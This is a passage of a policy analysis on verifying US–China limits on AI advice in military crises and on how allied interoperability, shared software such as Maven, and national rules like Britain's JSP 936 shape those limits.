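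A channel for AI incidents could help after something has gone wrong. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline through which one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. If AI had given bad advice, the government might explain that it moved a fleet because of a false warning. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe this explanation, since a government that had moved its ships on purpose might send the same message.

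Past experience gives reason to doubt that China would answer the hotline quickly. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts over the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Such a delay would make the hotline useless in the minutes after a missile warning, but the hotline might still help during a blockade. Kahl also wants both sides to agree on ways to confirm that official messages are genuine, and to promise not to fake them with AI. Governments can verify that a message is genuine by agreeing on codes in advance.

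Sun recommends joint crisis simulations, and Kahl proposes that each country announce exercises involving AI and share the safety lessons afterward. A joint exercise could show how each side's officers would handle a doubtful AI assessment, but they would know the other side was watching, so their behavior would be poor evidence of what they do in private. The exercise might still reveal misunderstandings before a real crisis, such as American players thinking "human control" meant checking the evidence while Chinese players thought it meant signing the order.

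The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked on such differences since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. The two teams wrote separate glossaries to clarify what each side meant by its terms, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. By October 2025, after six years of talks, they had not agreed on a shared glossary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) observes that the Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control more concretely, while the term was missing from the American vocabulary. Neither government has publicly endorsed the dialogue's latest proposals, though the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions.

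Intelligence collection is the only one of these tools that doesn't need China's cooperation. The White House has already ordered American agencies to prioritize collecting information on rivals' AI policies, and an intercepted message might show that a Chinese staff had relied on a model's forecast. But if American leaders made an accusation based on the intercept, Beijing could learn which communications the Americans can read, so they might know about a violation and say nothing. Public purchasing records are safer to cite but reveal little about what a staff actually uses.

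### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

Wider agreements have produced even less evidence about China. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contains voluntary commitments such as testing military AI and training its users. Dozens of governments joined, but China did not. The declaration has no inspections or penalties, so even if China had joined, other governments could not have used it to verify that China was keeping its commitments.

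A series of summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, has the same weakness. Neither the United States nor China joined the closing declaration at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The summits may still spread useful habits among other militaries, but an American president can't learn from them how a Chinese staff uses AI. The two countries' own talks are now a better place to ask.

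### How much confidence weak evidence can supply

A government's promise is weak evidence that it will comply if it would probably make the same promise while planning to cheat. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China will obey a ban on AI advice. They think China is 95% likely to announce its support if it means to obey and 85% likely if it means to cheat. The announcement should raise their confidence that China will obey to only about 53%.

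Failing to find a violation is stronger evidence of compliance when the search was likely to catch one. If intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of catching a violation and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing should raise officials' confidence that the rival is complying from 50% to 59%. To raise it to two-thirds, the agencies would need a 50% chance of catching a violation. If officials started at 20%, reaching two-thirds would require an 87.5% chance, which seems unachievable when the agencies would have to monitor conversations inside a secure headquarters.

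Several weak tools can provide more assurance together than any one alone. If intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, finding nothing would raise confidence in compliance from 50% to about 74%, which is above the two-thirds threshold. Starting from 20%, confidence would reach only 42%. The failures would probably be related, though, because a leader who keeps AI advice within a small, loyal group hides it from all three at once.

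Confidence-building measures could persuade officials who are already fairly trusting to accept limits, but they can't do much to persuade those who have good reason to expect cheating. Given the PLA's interest in AI advice, the initial estimate of the chance that China would comply with a complete ban should be closer to 20% than to 50%.

Verification could also deter violations, which this calculation leaves out. If China valued an agreement and getting caught would end it, even a modest chance of exposure might be enough to make China comply. For the same reason, a ban that Chinese leaders wanted for themselves would be much easier to trust. Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about boundaries in public, although he was not offering to give up AI advice at the September summit. Xi called there for AI to remain under human control, while Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly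 where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

### Limits that need proof

A government doesn't need to verify its rival's restraint before adopting limits that mainly protect it from its own mistakes. These limits include the source check, testing a model before using it, asking it the same question several times, and warning readers that AI wrote an assessment. They catch American errors whether or not China does the same. Opponents have reason to demand verification first only where the delay a safeguard causes could lose a battle.

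Human control over nuclear launch is also worth keeping even without verification. An American president gains little from handing the launch decision to a machine just because China might have done so, as long as enough American forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Verification would still be useful, since each side would worry less about a machine starting a war by mistake. A writer for the think tank CNAS (2022) reported that neither side trusted the other to keep humans in nuclear command, and the 2024 statement gave them no way to check.

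A ban on AI advice in strategic crises requires proof that the rival is complying, because a country that obeys the ban gives up the whole advantage and relies on its rival to do the same. Today's tools probably can't provide that proof. An official could still support the ban without it, but only by arguing that unrestricted advice is so dangerous that the United States would be safer restricting itself alone.

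Some limits are meant to reassure a rival, so their value depends on what the rival can verify. Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would require a human to authorize any AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. Even an unverified promise would bind the officers ordered to follow it, and might prevent an accident. But Chinese leaders who feared an attack on their command systems would not feel much safer, because they could not inspect the American software that might carry it out.

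A government may be able to observe a rival's actions even when it can't observe the advice behind them. For instance, after a collision between warships, the two countries could agree to send no more ships within 100 miles of the site for 24 hours. Satellites and patrol aircraft could confirm that both were complying. Each staff could use whatever AI it liked, but finishing a plan four hours sooner would give neither side a head start, and both would have time to check their sources. Such a pause would be a bad idea after one country had seized territory, because the attacker could use the 24 hours to fortify its position.

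## How allied interoperability presses on national limits

Governments that limit AI advice have to work with allies that may not share the limit. Allied officers plan together, read each other's intelligence and increasingly use the same software. A country's limit can therefore weaken because its partners have none, or spread to partners that have to comply with it.

### Shared networks and Maven

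The United States wants to link its forces with those of its allies through a program called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the American part of the program has three pillars, which are sense, make sense and act. AI matters most to the "make sense" pillar, in which software organizes incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The Pentagon also plans to bring nuclear command and communications into the network, so an ally's data could one day inform a nuclear decision. The program is still far from complete, and in 2025 Congress's auditors recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for measuring its progress.

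NATO has moved faster by buying a finished product. On March 25, 2025, its communications agency, NCIA, acquired a version of Maven, the system American forces use for targeting, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). DefenseScoop reported that the purchase took six months from when the requirement was stated, and that the system's tools include large language models. A year later, Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that NATO was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters. Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026 to support military decision-making, as Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts the contract's value at $300 million.

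The United States and Britain have shared intelligence from intercepted communications under formal rules since 1946, in an arrangement that now includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An assessment that an American agency wrote with AI can reach a British minister through such channels, regardless of Britain's rules for its own analysts.

### The problem as Lin-Greenberg described it in 2020

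In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave the first full account of how AI might affect alliances. He expected trouble in operations, because some allies would have AI and others would not, and because governments dislike sharing the raw data that AI systems need. He also expected trouble in decision-making, because AI would leave allies less time for the slow bargaining through which they reach agreement, and because they would trust the technology to different degrees. In a 2018 survey that he cites, 13% of people in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 40% in Poland.

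NATO's headquarters now share one system, which narrows the gap between members with AI and members without it, at least among headquarters staff. Language models also arrive already trained, so allies can use them on written reports without first pooling huge collections of images. The survey is old and covers the public, not officers. But the shortage of time is still a problem, and so is a danger that Lin-Greenberg saw in shared data, which is that an enemy can plant false information through the ally with the weakest security. If each of NATO's 32 members independently had a 1% chance of letting in false data in a given year, there would be a 28% chance that at least one did.

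### Being left out of fast planning

If an ally takes longer to check AI advice, its partners may make the plan before it finishes. But NATO takes political decisions by consensus, so in principle a two-hour source check in the slowest capital would delay every member by two hours.

Partners can also go around a slow ally. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, the United States planned some strikes, including those by stealth aircraft, outside NATO's shared planning system. Whether partners will wait depends on what the slow ally contributes. They will probably accept an hour's delay if they need its ports, but may inform it afterward if it offers only political support. A small country with a strict limit therefore risks losing influence over decisions that affect it. Fear of falling behind can also push governments to adopt AI in the first place, as The Japan Times (2024) noted when the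 Biden White House told American agencies to speed up their use of it.

NATO has lost decision time before and kept its consensus rule. According to Lin-Greenberg, analysts before 1978 thought that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. Soviet modernization cut preparation time to 14 days and deliberation time to four. NATO responded by improving its communications, holding more exercises, and giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures when there was no time for political approval. A two-hour check would have taken up about 2% of those four days, so even then a limit of that size would not have been NATO's main difficulty.

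In missile defense, no government can consult its allies while a missile is in flight. NATO considered authorizing commanders in advance to intercept incoming missiles. A country that wants a limit on AI advice in such cases has to negotiate it into the commanders' instructions beforehand.

### Receiving advice whose origin nobody can check

Allies often share only finished intelligence, meaning reports that leave out details of how the sender got the information. Lin-Greenberg described this in 2020 as a way to protect sources. At that time, a person had almost certainly written the report. Now that AI can draft it, the recipient may not know where the evidence came from or whether anyone checked the report against it.

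The problem is older than AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories that an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, had made up. The claims reached them through German intelligence, and the officials had almost no direct access to him. A source check by an American analyst would have confirmed that the German reports existed and supported the assessment, but it would not have revealed that the informant was lying.

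AI adds a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack is coming, and that a certain kind of warning is four times as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't. One such warning should raise the minister's estimate to 50%, and a second, independent one to 80%. But if an ally's software produced the second warning by summarizing the first, the estimate should stay at 50%. The minister can only know this if both warnings show what they are based on.

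Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies use secure multiparty computation, which lets several countries feed secret data into one calculation and see only the result. An alliance could use it to find missile launchers without any member revealing its images. But an analyst required to check the sources behind the result could not open them, because the method is designed to keep them secret.

A country that bans all AI-written material would have trouble enforcing the ban on what its allies send. It could refuse unlabeled reports, but then it might miss a real warning. Requiring its own staff to label, check or discount such material would be easier to enforce. AI rules are only one of many obstacles to sharing. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) lists five obstacles in American intelligence sharing, including mistrust, security barriers and incompatible systems, none of them specific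 to AI.

### Buying a larger ally's software

NATO chose Maven partly because the United States already used it. Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of the alliance's two top commanders, said Maven was the fastest way to meet urgent needs and that Palantir had "no real competitor", according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*.

Much of the European debate is about whether Washington could turn the software off. Palantir says neither it nor the US government can shut down NATO's Maven (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes similar "kill switch" worries in London, which announced an AI partnership with Washington in September to make the two militaries more interoperable. American restrictions on foreign access to some advanced models added to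 these fears, according to Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push*.

The software's ordinary settings may matter more than an off switch for limiting AI advice. A company that builds for the Pentagon has to satisfy officials who want models free of usage restrictions, so it has less reason to add a warning label or a step that holds an assessment until someone approves it. An ally using the same software can still order its staff to check sources by hand, but only if the software shows those sources. Otherwise, the ally has to pay for a change, give up the rule or buy different software.

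Germany has decided to buy an alternative to Palantir's software. Thomas Daum, who heads its military cyber defense, said it was "simply inconceivable at the moment to grant industry staff access to the national database" (Euronews, 2026). The alternatives on Germany's shortlist can't match Palantir's software, but officials expect them to cover about 80% of the military's needs within a year, according to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters investigation (2026). By that estimate, Germany's rule would leave about a fifth of those needs unmet, at least at first. German officers assigned to NATO headquarters will presumably still use Maven.

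Other governments are also looking for substitutes. France wants a usable version of its own system, Arcadia, by mid-2027, and the Netherlands plans to switch to European software within two years. But buying from a closer ally still creates dependence, though on a smaller scale. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites internal notes showing that Berlin fears Arcadia would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on France.

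### Limits that allies have set

Britain has one of the most detailed public policies, JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers software that develops courses of action, but not common office tools when the risk from their output is low. Documents and images made with AI "must clearly state that AI has been used in their production", and the policy's own foreword discloses that AI helped to write it. When AI gives advice to an operator, staff should also identify other sources of information and where those came from. This is a recommendation, since the ministry uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

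Before British forces use AI developed abroad, the Ministry of Defence requires a designated senior officer to be satisfied that it meets British policy. The ministry notes that allies may share AI outputs as well as systems. If the requirement covers outputs, an American assessment written with AI would need the same approval, and no officer could approve every such report in a crisis. However, the ministry lets staff depart from requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk.

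Practice may be looser than the written policy. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a freedom-of-information request showed the ministry doesn't track this use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify AI output. Some of that use may fall under the exemption for office tools, but an ally can't safely assume that an unlabelled British paper was written entirely by people.

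Germany's limit, by contrast, restricts who may supply the software and see the data, but not what a commander may ask an AI system. A German staff could comply fully and still act on AI advice that no one had checked.

NATO's members, including the United States, adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability is the closest to the source check, because staff must know a claim's sources to trace it. But the principles are general, carry no penalties, and leave much of the checking to each country. A NATO board has been developing a certification standard that could make them more specific.

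Current US policy has some of the same elements. It includes testing and, with exceptions, requires intelligence agencies to disclose AI's role in their products, but it gives more weight to speed of adoption. The British ministry also wants to adopt AI quickly, but it argues that ethical review helps projects succeed and increases trust among allies. Annett observes that the American emphasis on speed tends to make alignment with multinational norms a lower priority. This makes British or German staffs more likely to receive material that their own rules would have barred them from producing.

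### National caveats in past coalitions

Coalitions have long worked with members that restrict their own forces. In Afghanistan, many governments placed national restrictions, known as caveats, on where their troops could go and what they could do. Germany kept most of its soldiers in the north, while American, British, Canadian and Dutch troops did much of the heaviest fighting in the south. The caveats caused resentment and left commanders with fewer units they could move, but the operation continued for years.

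When Germany sent Tornado reconnaissance jets to Afghanistan in 2007, it attached a caveat that allowed only restricted sharing of their results with the separate US-led counterterrorism mission, but the jets still flew for the NATO force. In 2011 Germany stayed out of the Libyan war and withdrew its crews from NATO's radar planes over the Mediterranean. Other allies carried on the air campaign, and Germany relieved some of the pressure on its partners by sending crews to fly radar planes over Afghanistan.

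These cases suggest that an alliance can tolerate a national limit if planners know about it in advance and someone else can do the work. A limit on AI advice may be easier to accommodate than a limit on troops, because it usually takes hours of staff time and does not put others in more danger. But it can also affect more people. One government that is still checking an assessment can hold up a decision that needs everyone's consent, whereas a German battalion that stayed in the north did not stop a Canadian one from moving.

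Technical incompatibility was also a serious obstacle in Afghanistan. Lin-Greenberg writes that forces from more than three dozen countries arrived with computer networks that mostly could not communicate with each other. NATO solved much of this problem with sharing agreements and a common network. Allies could handle differences in AI rules the same way, by agreeing to attach a standard label to each report showing whether AI wrote it and who checked it.

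### When allies raise standards

A buyer's rules can change what a supplier sells. Suppose it would cost a company $5 million to make its software show the source of every claim, and an ally will not sign a contract worth $30 million in profit without that feature. The company will build the feature and can then offer it to American customers at almost no extra cost. These figures are invented, but Poland's contract shows that allied sales are large enough to affect such decisions.

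Britain's approval rule could have this effect, since the responsible officer needs evidence about how a foreign system works and the supplier is the obvious source. A NATO certificate would have a stronger effect, because a company that failed to get one could lose many customers at once. NATO already has standardization agreements for thousands of systems and procedures, from refueling equipment to satellite images. Allies can also shape tools before anyone buys them. British and Canadian operators had a chance to do this in the DASH 3 experiment, which the organizers kept at a low security classification so that partners could join.

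Expertise can give even a small country influence. Lin-Greenberg points to Estonia, which used its knowledge of cyber warfare to play a leading role in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine. A country that became very good at testing AI advice might gain similar influence.

An ally's rules could change how American staffs handle AI advice, but there seems to be no public case of this so far. A large customer can also lower standards as well as raise them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon showed how much pressure it can put on a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

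### A crisis cell of three allies

Suppose three allies, A, B and C, run a joint crisis cell, and foreign troops are gathering near B's border. At noon, A, the largest ally, finishes an AI-written assessment that cites 40 reports. Ministers will meet at one o'clock to decide whether to send reinforcements to B through C's ports. By law, C's minister may not act on an AI-written assessment until a person has checked its sources.

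If one of C's analysts checks all 40 reports at three minutes each, the work ends at two o'clock and the meeting starts an hour late. Worse, A collected 24 of the reports and will not show them to C, so C's analyst can't finish the check.

The two countries can divide the work. C's analyst checks the 16 reports that C may see, which takes 48 minutes, while two of A's analysts check the other 24 in 36 minutes and sign for them. The check ends at 12:48 and nobody waits. C has to trust A's analysts, but it can test their work if A lets one cleared officer from C open six of the 24 reports at random. If A's analysts had missed three wrong citations among the 24, the officer would have about a 60% chance of opening at least one of them.

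| Option | Delay to the meeting | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| C checks all 40 reports after noon | One hour | A must open every report to C |
| A and C each check the reports they can see | None | C must accept A's signature |
| C's analyst joins the cell and checks reports as A adds them | None, or a few minutes | C must staff the cell from the start, and A must open its reports or sign for them |
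| Staff check only the eight decisive reports | None | C's law must allow a partial check |
| A and B begin steps they can reverse, and C joins after its check | None for A and B | C must accept less say over the first steps |
| C authorizes defensive steps in advance on unchecked warnings | None | C must accept some false alarms |

Dividing the check is probably the best choice for this meeting because it keeps C's rule and covers every citation. Authorizing defensive steps in advance suits an attack that leaves only ten minutes to respond, much as NATO gave its commanders more authority in the 1970s. C might let its forces raise their alert level on an unchecked warning but require the check before they fire.

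All three countries must agree on these arrangements before a crisis. A's analysts need permission to sign for their reports, and C's lawyers need to confirm that a foreign signature satisfies the law. A has a reason to cooperate beyond needing C's ports. If the check shows at 12:30 that a decisive report does not support the claim that an attack is near, A and B will also know before they move any troops.
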